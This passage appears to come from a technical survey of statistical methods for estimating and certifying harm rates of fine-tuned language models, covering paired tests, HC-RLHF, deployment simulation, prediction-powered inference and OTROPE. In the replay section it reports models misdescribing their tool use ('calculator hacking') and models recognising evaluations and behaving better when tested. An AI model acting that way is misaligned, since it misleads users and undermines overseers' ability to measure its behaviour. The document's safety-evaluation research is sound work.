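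The developer can conclude that the fine-tuned model is no worse if a fair coin, tossed once per disagreement, would give a or fewer heads with probability at most δ. With no disagreements against the fine-tuned model, five in its favour are enough, since (1/2)⁵ is about 3%. In the running example, 1,000 shared prompts would typically give about 40 disagreements against the fine-tuned model and 10 in its favour. A fair coin gives 40 or more heads in 50 tosses only about once in 84,000 attempts, so the developer would have strong evidence that harm had increased.

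The reference model's harm rate is 1%, so if fine-tuning had removed all harm, about 900 prompts would give a 95% chance of at least five disagreements in the fine-tuned model's favour. Showing the same improvement with the repaired off-policy limit took about 18,500 judged responses, even for two models only 0.07 nats apart.

The developer may already have the reference's judged responses to these prompts. The paired test can use them without reweighting, so the developer only needs to generate and judge the fine-tuned model's responses. But the prompts must not have been used in any way during fine-tuning, because a model trained to avoid the reference's recorded mistakes would do better on those prompts than on new ones.

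Two equally harmful models pass this test at most 5% of the time, however many prompts the developer uses. A developer who would accept a small increase in harm can instead set a margin, such as half a percentage point. Bowyer and colleagues give the usual normal approximation for paired data, which takes the difference between the two verdicts on each prompt and treats the differences as one sample. Suppose both models have a harm rate of 1% and the developer wants an 80% chance of showing that any increase is below half a percentage point. This takes about 4,900 prompts if every prompt is equally likely to lead to harm. If all the harm comes from the same 2% of prompts in both models, and each of those prompts leads to harm half the time, about 2,500 are enough because the models disagree less often.

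The exact version gives a higher upper limit than the normal approximation. The developer takes a Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the rate of disagreements against the new model and subtracts a lower limit on the rate in its favour, each with an error rate of δ/2. With 4,900 prompts and 49 disagreements each way, the limit on the increase is 0.58 percentage points instead of 0.33.

### A worked certificate: HC-RLHF

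Chittepu and colleagues build a held-out test into the training procedure itself. Their algorithm, HC-RLHF (High-Confidence Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback), splits the prompts into one set for training and one for a final safety test. A cost model, trained on people's choices of the more harmful of two responses, gives each response a score, with higher scores meaning more harm. Training then makes the model as helpful as possible subject to

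average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ

where τ is the developer's threshold. The term with K makes this constraint deliberately pessimistic. Training checks the same data again and again, so a model can come to satisfy a plain constraint on the average partly by luck. The extra margin makes the candidate more likely to pass on new prompts. K shrinks as the training batch and the safety-test set grow.

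The safety test uses the held-out set to compute a Student's t upper limit on the candidate's average cost, and the algorithm returns the candidate only if that limit is at most τ. It can return an unsafe model only if the limit is below that model's true average cost, which happens with probability at most δ.

The guarantee applies to the whole procedure, not to each model that passes. If training always produced unsafe candidates, the algorithm would reject at least 90% of them at δ = 0.1, but every model it returned would be unsafe.

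The paper doesn't specify which model writes the responses in the safety test. Its pseudocode loops over prompt–response pairs in the held-out set, while the text describes the held-out data as prompts. But the proof requires each cost to be an unbiased estimate of the candidate's average cost, which is true only if the candidate writes the responses. If the responses came from a fixed dataset, every candidate would get the same result, so the certificate makes sense only as an on-policy test.

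Chittepu and colleagues ran the algorithm 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, with δ = 0.1 and resampled training sets of 1,000 examples. It never returned an unsafe model. If the trials were independent, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the failure rate would be 9.5%, just below the 10% that δ allows, but they are not fully independent because the resampled sets share data. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, so this experiment doesn't show how well the test detects unsafe ones.

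Another experiment used Llama3.2-3B with 72,000 training examples and 4,000 for the safety test. It compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that constrains the average cost without a margin, and checked the resulting models on a large held-out dataset:

| Threshold τ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | safe | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| HC-RLHF | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |

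Each entry comes from a single trial, which Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge is too few to establish a failure rate. One would expect this pattern from adding a margin, since a stricter threshold allows less error.

The t limit's normality assumption is reasonable for 4,000 responses unless a few very rare ones are extremely harmful. Hoeffding's inequality, given in the paper's appendix, is an alternative. If the judge only labels responses as harmful or harmless, a developer could use the Clopper–Pearson limit, which doesn't assume normality. At δ = 0.1, the upper limit on the harm rate would be 0.058% if none of the 4,000 responses were harmful, and about 1.2% if 40 were.

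A yes-or-no judge would also avoid a weakness of average cost. If 99% of responses have a cost of −5 and 1% have a cost of 50, the average is −4.45, so the model meets a threshold of −4 even though one response in a hundred is extremely harmful. The cost model is also learned from human comparisons, so its mistakes carry over to the certificate. *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) offers a related guarantee on a policy's performance.

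HC-RLHF also assumes that the prompts people send after release come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues warn that users may rephrase harmful requests to get round a model's defences, and that prompts rare in training may become common.

### Replaying logged prompts through a new model

OpenAI has tested how well a model's responses to old prompts predict its behaviour after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and has the candidate model write the next response. An automated grader checks these responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about tool use. Because the candidate model writes the responses itself, the method needs no importance weights.

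The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a post about the same work, reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. In the 13 cases where the true rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12, while OpenAI's existing method, a set of deliberately difficult prompts, did so in 7.

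Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. On their main statistical score, averaged over all 20 categories, the simulation did no better than this forecast. But the simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by at least half, and these matter most to a developer looking for new harm.

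The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the rate after release was 35.2. A binomial limit would not have covered this error, because it allows for chance in the sample but not for differences between the test environment and the real one. For example, three cases in 200,000 simulated responses would give a 95% limit of about 3.9 per 100,000, a ninth of the true rate.

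Such differences caused most of the large errors. To separate the causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on its own logged conversations and compared the result with its real behaviour. Any gap had to come from the test environment, for example from tools that responded differently. They then ran it in the same environment on conversations from GPT-5.2, so only the conversations changed. They estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

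Even this method is partly off-policy, because in a long conversation the earlier replies come from the old model and the user has reacted to them. A candidate that tends to lead conversations somewhere dangerous over several turns could not do so in this setup. Williams and colleagues simulated only one response at a time because early experiments with several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

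Real conversations also make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual as a result. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with nearly all transcripts from conventional tests.

Giving an untested model tools brings back the concern about letting it act in the world, so Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools' responses. They gave this second model the original transcript, a copy of the code, records of earlier tool calls and read-only access to network services. When another model was shown a real and a simulated transcript and asked to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give. A developer can therefore sample an agent's behaviour without letting it act on live systems, but the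 estimate depends on how realistic the imitation is.

Outside evaluators can't access private logs, but they can use public ones. Williams and colleagues tested this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

Simulation can't find very rare harms by itself. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues also searched about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. They calculated that a behaviour with a rate of 0.00286% would have only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They found no new kinds, which rules out new misbehaviour above that rate if the search catches everything that occurs at least ten times. They tested that assumption on only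 one known case.

### When reuse costs less

Fresh responses cost money to generate and judge, so reusing old ones can still be cheaper. Let a fresh judged response cost 1 unit and an old one cost r. If the old response already has a verdict, r is only the cost of scoring it with the fine-tuned model. Scoring a response is cheaper than generating one because the model can process all the tokens of a finished response at once. r might be 0.1 if the judge is a cheap automated one, and 0.001 if it is a human expert.

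Matching one fresh response takes roughly exp(L) old ones, so reuse breaks even when r × exp(L) = 1, or

L = log(1/r)

The table applies this to a sample worth 299 fresh responses:

| r | Break-even L (nats) | Per token, 500-token responses | Old responses needed at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.0046 | 2,990 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.0092 | 29,900 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.0138 | 299,000 |

In the running example, L reaches 2.3 nats at 52 tokens and 6.9 nats at 156.

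This rule underestimates how many old responses are needed. If the log weights are normally distributed, matching the variance of fresh sampling takes about exp(2L) old responses, which halves the break-even values to 1.2 and 3.5 nats. In the earlier comparison of 500-token models at L = 1.05, the reweighted estimate of the change in harm had seven times the variance of the fresh comparison, whereas exp(L) is only 2.9. A guaranteed limit requires even more old responses.

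The number of old responses matters too. With L = 6.9, 10,000 judged responses are worth about ten fresh ones. Reuse would break even at r = 0.001, but it would replace only about ten fresh responses, which are too few to prove much.

Reuse still works best for neighbouring checkpoints. At L = 0.07, the reweighted difference needed about a tenth as many responses as a fresh comparison, so it would be worth using even if scoring took a lot of compute.

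Having many candidates also helps. Suppose the developer has no judged reference responses yet and wants to evaluate J candidates, all at about the same distance from the reference. Judging a new reference set and scoring it for every candidate costs less than fresh sampling if

L < log( J / (1 + J × r) )

For a single candidate, the right-hand side is negative, so collecting a new reference set is never worthwhile. For 20 candidates, the right-hand side is 3.0 nats at r = 0.001 and 1.9 nats at r = 0.1. A developer could use the weighted estimates to choose the most promising of the 20, then judge 299 fresh responses from it. Because this final test uses new data, the developer doesn't need to correct the test's error rate for the 19 rejected candidates.

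Expensive verdicts are another reason to reuse responses. If a specialist charges $50 per response, 299 fresh verdicts cost about $15,000 per candidate, or $300,000 for 20. But the break-even distance grows only with the logarithm of the price. If fresh responses become ten times as expensive and scoring costs stay the same, the break-even L rises by 2.3 nats, which corresponds to 52 more tokens in the running example.

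## Reusing human labels and user logs

The best argument for keeping old data is that human judgement is expensive. Some reactions can't be measured at all before release, because finding out whether real users would follow a piece of bad medical advice requires giving it to them.

That argument supports reusing the labels, but importance weighting also reuses the samples. A developer can reuse the labels without the samples. The fine-tuned model generates new responses, which need no weights, and a cheap automatic judge labels them. The developer then uses the old human labels only to correct the judge. This correction works only if the judge's mistakes on the reference model's responses are a good guide to its mistakes on the fine-tuned model's.

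### Correcting an automatic judge

Let h be a trusted human rater's verdict on a response and g the automatic judge's verdict. The judge's error is e = h − g, which is 1 for missed harm, −1 for a false alarm and 0 when the two agree. The developer has both verdicts for n reference responses, but only the judge's verdict for N fresh responses from the fine-tuned model.

The direct method ignores the human labels:

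direct estimate = (g₁ + … + g_N) / N, over the fresh responses

The bias of an estimate based on a judge's ratings is the judge's average error on the fine-tuned model's responses, and rating more responses won't reduce it. Xiang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 671 billion parameters, to judge which of two responses people would prefer. The win rates it estimated for four models were off by 15 to 23 percentage points.

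Prediction-powered inference (PPI) adds the judge's average error on the labelled reference responses:

PPI estimate = direct estimate + (e₁ + … + eₙ) / n

Xiang and colleagues show that the bias of prediction-powered inference (PPI) is the judge's average error on the reference model's responses minus its average error on the fine-tuned model's responses. PPI is therefore unbiased only if the two averages are equal.

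The doubly robust estimate multiplies each error by the response's sequence weight before averaging:

doubly robust estimate = direct estimate + (w₁e₁ + … + wₙeₙ) / n

As Bhargava and colleagues prove for their version, this is unbiased if either the judge or the weights are right.

Suppose that in the running example, where harm rose from 1% to 4%, the judge misses half of all harmful responses and never raises a false alarm. With unlimited fresh responses, the estimates are:

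| Estimate | 2 tokens, on average | 500 tokens, typical batch of 10,000 labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| PPI | 0.025 | about 0.025 |
| PPI++ | 0.014 | about 0.014 |
| Doubly robust | 0.04 | about 0.02 |
| Truth | 0.04 | 0.04 |

PPI is wrong here even though the judge misses the same share of harmful responses from both models. The fine-tuned model writes four times as many harmful responses, so the judge misses four times as many. PPI can also overestimate harm. If fine-tuning had cut the harm rate to 0.25%, PPI would give 0.625%, two and a half times the true rate.

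PPI++ is a variant of PPI that starts from the reference's labelled harm rate and adds λ times the difference between the judge's averages for the two models. The formula for λ minimises variance on the assumption that both sets of responses come from the same distribution. In the example, λ is about 0.25, so the estimate stays close to the reference's harm rate of 0.01. This tuning makes the new model look like the reference, so a safety test could miss an increase in harm. When Xiang and colleagues estimated GPT-4's win rate from the labelled responses of a weaker model, the average error was 0.301 with PPI++ and 0.086 with ordinary PPI.

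A developer who assumed that the judge misses half of all harm could double the direct estimate, which gives the right answer here. But fine-tuning can also change the kind of harm, and the old labels don't show how often the judge misses kinds of harm that the reference model never produced.

PPI is safer when the rater labels some of the fresh responses. The labelled and unlabelled responses then come from the same model, so the estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the judge is. In the example, the variance from the labels falls from 0.038/n to about 0.020/n, so the developer needs roughly half as many expert labels as without the judge.

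That saving doesn't apply when certifying that harm is rare, because only the expert can rule out harm that the judge misses. Suppose the judge flags none of 10,000 fresh responses and an expert finds no harm in a random subset of them. If the developer splits the 5% error rate equally between the two checks, getting an upper limit below 1% on the harm rate takes about 380 expert labels, compared with 299 using the expert alone.

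### Why the doubly robust estimate degenerates

The doubly robust estimate is correct on average at any length, but at 500 tokens its correction is usually close to zero. The correction can't exceed the average weight times the largest possible error, which is 1. In a typical batch of 10,000, the average weight is about 0.006, so the correction is at most 0.006, but it would need to be 0.02 to remove the direct estimate's error. In practice it is usually below 0.001, so the doubly robust estimate is almost the same as the direct estimate.

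Xiang and colleagues state this as a general proposition. Suppose that, each with probability at least 1 − d, the average weight is at most a and the direct estimate is off by at least b. If C is the largest possible error of the judge, then with probability at least 1 − 2d,

|doubly robust estimate − truth| ≥ b − C × a

In simulations with known weights and a strong shift between the old and new distributions, the predicted minimum error was 5.03, and the smallest observed error was 6.12. With milder shifts, the predicted minimum was negative and therefore uninformative.

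The proposition also gives a lower bound on the variance, which comes from the rare batches with enormous weights. The lower bound assumes that the judge's error is always above some positive number. Yes-or-no harm verdicts violate this assumption, because the judge is right about most responses and so has zero error on them. The bound on the estimate's error doesn't need the assumption, so it still applies to harm.

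### Matching responses by meaning

Xiang and colleagues replace the sequence weights with weights based on how similar the labelled responses are to the fresh ones. Their method, OTROPE, converts each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then gives each labelled response a weight vᵢ, with the weights positive or zero and adding up to 1:

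OTROPE estimate = direct estimate + v₁e₁ + … + vₙeₙ

The weights come from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving a pile of material into a new shape with the least total effort. Each fresh response has a share of 1/N, and the method chooses weights for the labelled responses that minimize the total distance between embeddings when moving the labelled responses onto the fresh ones.

Because the weights on the labelled responses are not fixed in advance, the exact solution assigns each fresh response's whole share to the nearest labelled response. If three of four fresh responses are nearest to labelled response A and the fourth to B, A gets a weight of 0.75 and B gets 0.25. So OTROPE assumes that the judge makes the same error on a fresh response as on its nearest labelled neighbour. The implementation smooths the weights by spreading each share over several neighbours.

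No weight can exceed 1 and the method doesn't use token probabilities, so response length does no direct damage. It also works for models that a user can reach only through an interface. In exchange, Xiang and colleagues need three assumptions:

- The reference can produce responses close to anything the fine-tuned model writes, as measured in the embedding space.
- The judge's error depends only on the embedding and changes smoothly. If two embeddings are a distance s apart, the errors differ by at most K × s for some fixed K.
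- Enough reference responses lie near each fresh one. The probability of falling within a small radius η must be at least proportional to η^d₀, where d₀ is roughly the number of independent directions in which the embeddings vary.

Under all three, the estimate converges on the truth, with an error of order

N^(−1/2) + n^(−1/d₀) + N^(−1/d)

where d is the dimension of the embedding. Xiang and colleagues estimate d₀ at 24 to 29 on their data. With d₀ = 24, halving the middle term takes 2²⁴ times as many labels, or about 17 million times as many. This is an upper limit on the error and the real error may shrink faster, but it is a very weak promise.

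A further theorem shows that the method has a form of double robustness. If the judge's largest error over all possible responses shrinks to zero, the estimate converges whatever the weights are. This is of little use for estimating harm, because a yes-or-no judge's largest error stays at 1 until it agrees with the rater about every possible response.

### OTROPE's results

None of the tests measured harm. In the synthetic tests, OTROPE had much smaller errors than the alternatives under a moderate shift (0.24, versus 0.96 for the doubly robust estimate and 2.03 for PPI). At the strongest shift in the main experiment, its error was 2.9 on a true value of about 8. The simulated embedding consisted of exactly the two quantities that, apart from random noise, determined the outcome, and a real embedding can't be expected to be that informative.

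The real data were people's choices between pairs of responses, from the benchmarks RewardBench 2 and Chatbot Arena. The quantity to estimate was how often people prefer a new model's response to an opponent's. The labels came from comparisons involving older or weaker models, such as Koala-13B for the two OpenAI models in the table. Five small language models served as judges, and a learned rule combined their verdicts. With 1,400 to 1,600 labelled comparisons, the average errors over ten repetitions were:

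| New model | True win rate | Importance sampling | Doubly robust | PPI | OTROPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human writers | 0.870 | 0.263 | 0.129 | 0.105 | 0.071 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.843 | 0.273 | 0.125 | 0.139 | 0.103 |
| GPT-4 | 0.755 | 0.414 | 0.088 | 0.086 | 0.049 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.607 | 0.272 | 0.065 | 0.075 | 0.010 |

OTROPE was the most accurate in every row, and both of its parts contributed to its accuracy. For the mixture of Claude and human writers, the error was about 0.26 with either the judges or the matching alone. The importance-sampling and doubly robust columns don't show how those methods perform with exact weights, because token probabilities were unavailable. Xiang and colleagues instead estimated the ratios from the output of a classifier trained to tell old responses from new ones.

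The advantage also depended on how much the embeddings were compressed. Xiang and colleagues normally reduced them to 128 numbers. When they kept only 64, the error for GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 0.010 to 0.076, barely better than PPI's 0.080. The assumption that old responses lie close to new ones looked doubtful on RewardBench 2. For 94% of the new model's responses there, the nearest labelled response was more than twice as far away as the nearest other response from the new model.

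An estimate that is off by five percentage points is tolerable for a win rate of 75% but useless for a harm rate that has to stay below 1%. The error might well be smaller for a rare verdict, since the judge would be right about nearly every response. But it would have to be at least ten times smaller, and these experiments give no evidence about whether it would be.

### Whether similar text is equally harmful

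*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* warns that texts differing only by a negation may have similar semantic embeddings yet lead to completely different outcomes. For example, "It is safe to double the dose" and "It is not safe to double the dose" differ by one word, and a wrong number in a dosage table changes even less of the text.

OTROPE needs the embedding to preserve the judge's error rather than harm itself, because there is nothing to correct when the judge detects the dangerous sentence. But the harmful responses a judge misses are the ones that look harmless, and an embedding model may well place them near responses that are harmless. OTROPE would then match a missed harmful response to a harmless one that the judge labelled correctly, and the correction would be zero.

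The same thing happens when fine-tuning creates a new kind of harm. The labelled responses contain no example of it, so every fresh example has a harmless nearest neighbour, however good the embedding is. OTROPE still does better than importance weighting, which would give an estimate of zero, because its fresh responses include the new harm. Its estimate is as good as the automatic judge.

A developer can check how often labelled responses that are close together in the embedding have the same judge error. But this tests the embedding on the reference model's text, and the doubtful cases are in the fine-tuned model's text.

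OTROPE gives no finite-sample guarantee. Xiang and colleagues prove how the error shrinks as the samples grow, but a confidence limit would need the constant K from the smoothness assumption. No sample can establish K, because it may miss a single pair of very similar responses whose different errors could make K enormous. Unlike the repaired off-policy limit on harm, which relied only on known facts about the weights, OTROPE relies on an assumption about meaning.

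### Rankings from a fixed list

Bhargava and colleagues consider a model that produces a ranked list of K responses, which a person then reorders by preference. A model scores a point when its top response is also the person's favourite. They define direct, importance-weighted and doubly robust estimates of that score.

They avoid the problem of long responses by assuming a fixed list of L responses to each prompt, for example the L most frequent ones, and rescaling each model's probabilities to sum to 1 over that list. Their simulations use L = 7. They also weight each set of K responses without regard to order, because the person's favourite depends only on which responses are in the set. If people rank the entire list, both models produce the same set and every weight is 1.

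This works for comparing answers from a short list. For estimating harm, though, the list leaves out anything the fine-tuned model has newly learned to write, so new harm is given a probability of zero. Preferences are also only relative, so a person's favourite among K responses can still be dangerous.

### Retraining the judge on reweighted labels

The weights can also be used to train the judge. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of responses by the original model. As fine-tuning changes the model, its responses look less like those pairs, and the reward model gets worse at scoring the new responses. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) retrain the reward model on the same pairs, giving more weight to pairs that the current model is more likely to write.

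The weight of a pair is the product of the two responses' sequence weights, so for two 500-token responses it multiplies a thousand token ratios. The paper's guarantee bounds the extra loss from training on a finite sample, and the bound is proportional to the largest possible weight, which is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ in the running example.

In their language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise the weights to the power 0.001. A weight of a billion becomes 1.02, and one of 10⁴³ becomes about 1.1, so the retraining is close to ordinary unweighted training. On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, the win rate against reference summaries still rose from 62.9% with standard training to 73.6%, as judged by a larger reward model instead of human raters.

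It is unclear how much of that gain came from the weights, because the method also changes which earlier model the training penalises departures from. In a separate run, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method with one retraining reached 68.6%. These are single runs, so the difference of about one point could be noise.

A retrained judge still gives a direct estimate of harm. It may make fewer errors on the fine-tuned model's responses, but the developer can't tell how many it makes without human labels on some of those responses.

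### Logs in which users or tools reply

In a conversation, or when a model uses tools, changing one response can change everything that follows. Importance weighting can handle this in principle. Given the same conversation so far, a user or tool has the same probability of giving each reply whichever model is running, so these probabilities cancel. The weight of a logged conversation is then the product of the probability ratios for the model's own tokens, of which there are more than in a single response.

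*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* replaces the weights with a simulation. A neural network learns from an old agent's logs how the environment responds to actions. In each simulated run, the new agent acts, the network generates the environment's next state as a compressed list of numbers, and an adapter translates the list into a form the agent can read before it acts again. Another component predicts the reward at each step, and the estimate is the average total reward over many runs.

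The tests covered four tasks, including online shopping and question answering. For most of them, the researchers made five versions of an agent that acted at random 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. With half the actions random, the logarithm of a run's weight reached 18 to 35 nats, depending on the task. The simulation ranked the versions fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.82 (1 would be a perfect ranking), compared with 0.48 for the best of the older methods. But assuming that more random actions make an agent worse would probably have ranked them about as well. The uncertainty is also large because there were only five versions. For the lowest correlation, 0.67, the 95% interval runs from −0.91 to 1.

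A correct ranking doesn't give a harm rate either. The paper says its measure doesn't test whether the estimated values are right, and that it offers no bound on the total error. Mistakes in one simulated reply can carry over into later steps. The network also has little basis for predicting how the environment responds to actions the old agent never took, which may be the dangerous ones.

The method is also biased towards simulated replies that lead to situations where the new agent's later actions have high probability. A real website's response to a click doesn't depend on what the agent will do next. The bias arises because the formula multiplies by the new agent's probabilities without dividing by the old agent's, which are left out partly because they are unavailable. With the division, the later ratios would average 1 after every reply and the bias would disappear. In tests on a single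 random seed, removing the bias made the rankings worse, so it may help with ranking while still distorting the values.

### Logs in which users choose the model

Real users' reactions are also harder to compare across models when users choose which model to use. Suppose half of users are cautious and half are casual. Shown the same responses, cautious users report 4% of them as harmful and casual users report 1%. If 80% of cautious users choose the old model and 80% of casual users choose the new one, the old model's reported harm rate is 3.4% and the new one's is 1.6%, even if the two models write the same text. Importance weighting can't correct this difference, because every weight is 1 when both models are equally likely to write each response.

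Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, combine such logs with two other sources. One is a small experiment that assigns models to users at random. The other is replay, in which each model writes new responses to stored prompts. They prove that the experiment and the replay are enough:

model's value = average, over its replayed responses, of the experiment's average outcome for that prompt and response

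The logs can only make this estimate more precise. They can't replace the experiment.

The formula is a direct estimate with a scoring rule learned from randomly assigned users. It replaces errors in the weights with errors in the scoring rule, which will be rough if the experiment is small. The theorem also assumes that replay is faithful, that the experiment covers the same kinds of prompts and responses, and that a user's hidden traits affect the response only through the prompt. Jin and Syrgkanis say this last condition fails in multi-turn conversations.

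For a safety decision, the main limitation is that the theorem covers only models tested in the experiment. A developer would therefore have to give the unreleased model to some real users, and could then estimate its harm rate from those users' outcomes alone. The other sources reduce the number of users needed for that estimate.

Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, don't need a deliberate experiment because a language model already chooses its words at random. For each prompt, the developer logs the response the user saw, a second response the same model could have given, and their relative probability. Each logged prompt then serves as a small experiment on one user. Averaging over many users shows how a feature of the response, such as a friendly tone, affects what users do, even if hidden traits influence both the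 prompts and the outcomes.

The probability ratio here compares two responses from one model, so it doesn't depend on how much a new model differs from an old one. The estimated effect is that of the feature as the deployed model produces it, along with whatever tends to accompany it. A developer might learn that stating medical advice confidently makes users more likely to act on it, but would still have to sample the fine-tuned model to find out how often it gives such advice.
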